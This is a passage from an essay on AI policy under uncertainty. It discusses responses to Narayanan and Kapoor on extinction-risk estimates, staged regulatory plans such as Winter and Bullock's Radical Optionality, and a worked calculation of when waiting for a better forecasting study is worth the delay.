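Aryeh Englander replied that uncertainty about the risk weakens confident claims on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they could be confident that a policy would raise or lower it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander agreed, but suggested that the policies should also do good if the risk is high. In the worked example, checking only the late future would favour waiting, which is the worst plan in the other future.

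A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting site, defended the numbers as a way to make disagreements precise. In her example, one person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Each could also say how much their estimate would change if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand if it happened.

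Those figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the person's stated total. But the error supports her case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said "negligible" before the attack and "worrying" after it.

None of these replies addresses the argument about legitimacy, which concerns who may impose a burden rather than how large it is. That argument is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research grant. But an absolute rule against imposing burdens on the basis of a disputed model would be hard to accept, since governments restricted people's freedom in March 2020 partly because of a model whose assumptions were in dispute.

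### Staged action in AI policy

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should favour policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reports of harmful incidents and more technical expertise in government. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, for instance by monitoring how people misuse AI.

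They were less hopeful about compromise on other questions. Limiting powerful AI to a few closely supervised companies might help contain a superintelligence. But if AI is an ordinary technology, those limits would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few systems with the same weaknesses. Encouraging open models, which anyone can download and run, has the opposite advantages and risks, so this choice is a real case of Ma's missing middle plan.

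Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that governments cautiously promote open models for now and be ready to change course. Changing course would be hard, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. By contrast, a government that restricts open models this year can allow them next year. This difference favours delay if the danger is real, though delay also has drawbacks if it isn't.

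Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* comes closer to the staged plan. It argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but build the ability to regulate quickly. That means collecting information from developers, testing models before release, protecting whistleblowers and writing legal definitions that officials can update. The paper expects the burden on companies to be negligible and most of the cost to fall on taxpayers. The main reason it gives for starting now is that such institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for clear evidence will be too late.

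Winter and Bullock make a good case that the first stage costs little if AI arrives late. It is less certain that this stage would help enough if AI arrives early. A government could have excellent information and still lack the political support to use it, and in the example the staged plan would then cost about 70 instead of 35. They also write that almost anything governments do to improve the odds even slightly would be worth its cost. That argument is too broad, since it would also justify the heavy regulation they want to avoid.

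In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restricting which models companies may release and for making society more resilient to misuse. They also discuss why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. That reluctance matters for any staged plan, because if nobody funds the first stage, the plan amounts to waiting.

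These works compare policies by argument, whereas the Colorado analysts ran theirs through thousands of simulated futures. Readers of these works therefore can't tell how much worse the early future would have to be before the recommendations changed.

### When to wait for a better model

Ma also described a catch-22. If AI is coming soon, people need to act fast, but to know whether it is, they need good models, which take time to build. The example can provide an estimate of how much would be lost by that delay.

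Suppose the government thinks early arrival has a 30% chance, so the staged plan costs 18.9 on average. A research team offers a study that will give the right answer 80% of the time, whichever future is coming. If the answer is "early", the chance rises to 63% and the government should act early. If the answer is "late", the chance falls to about 10% and it should wait. Following the study would cost 12.6 on average, 6.3 less than the staged plan.

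The government can't use the study until it is finished. If the delay would add 21 billion to the cost of an early arrival, it would add 30% of that, or 6.3 billion, to the average cost, which would cancel the saving. A shorter delay would be worthwhile.

A study that is right only 60% of the time would be worthless, even if it were free and instant, because it would move the chance to either 39% or 22%, and the staged plan is the cheapest at both. With these costs, a study can change the plan only if it is right more than about 63% of the time.

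The same calculation can help decide which AI forecasting research to pay for. Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research might change plans. Another curve fitted to METR's existing results probably wouldn't change many, because those results can't show which shape of growth is right. A government could also fund the first stage of its preparations while the study runs, so that waiting for the results would do less harm.
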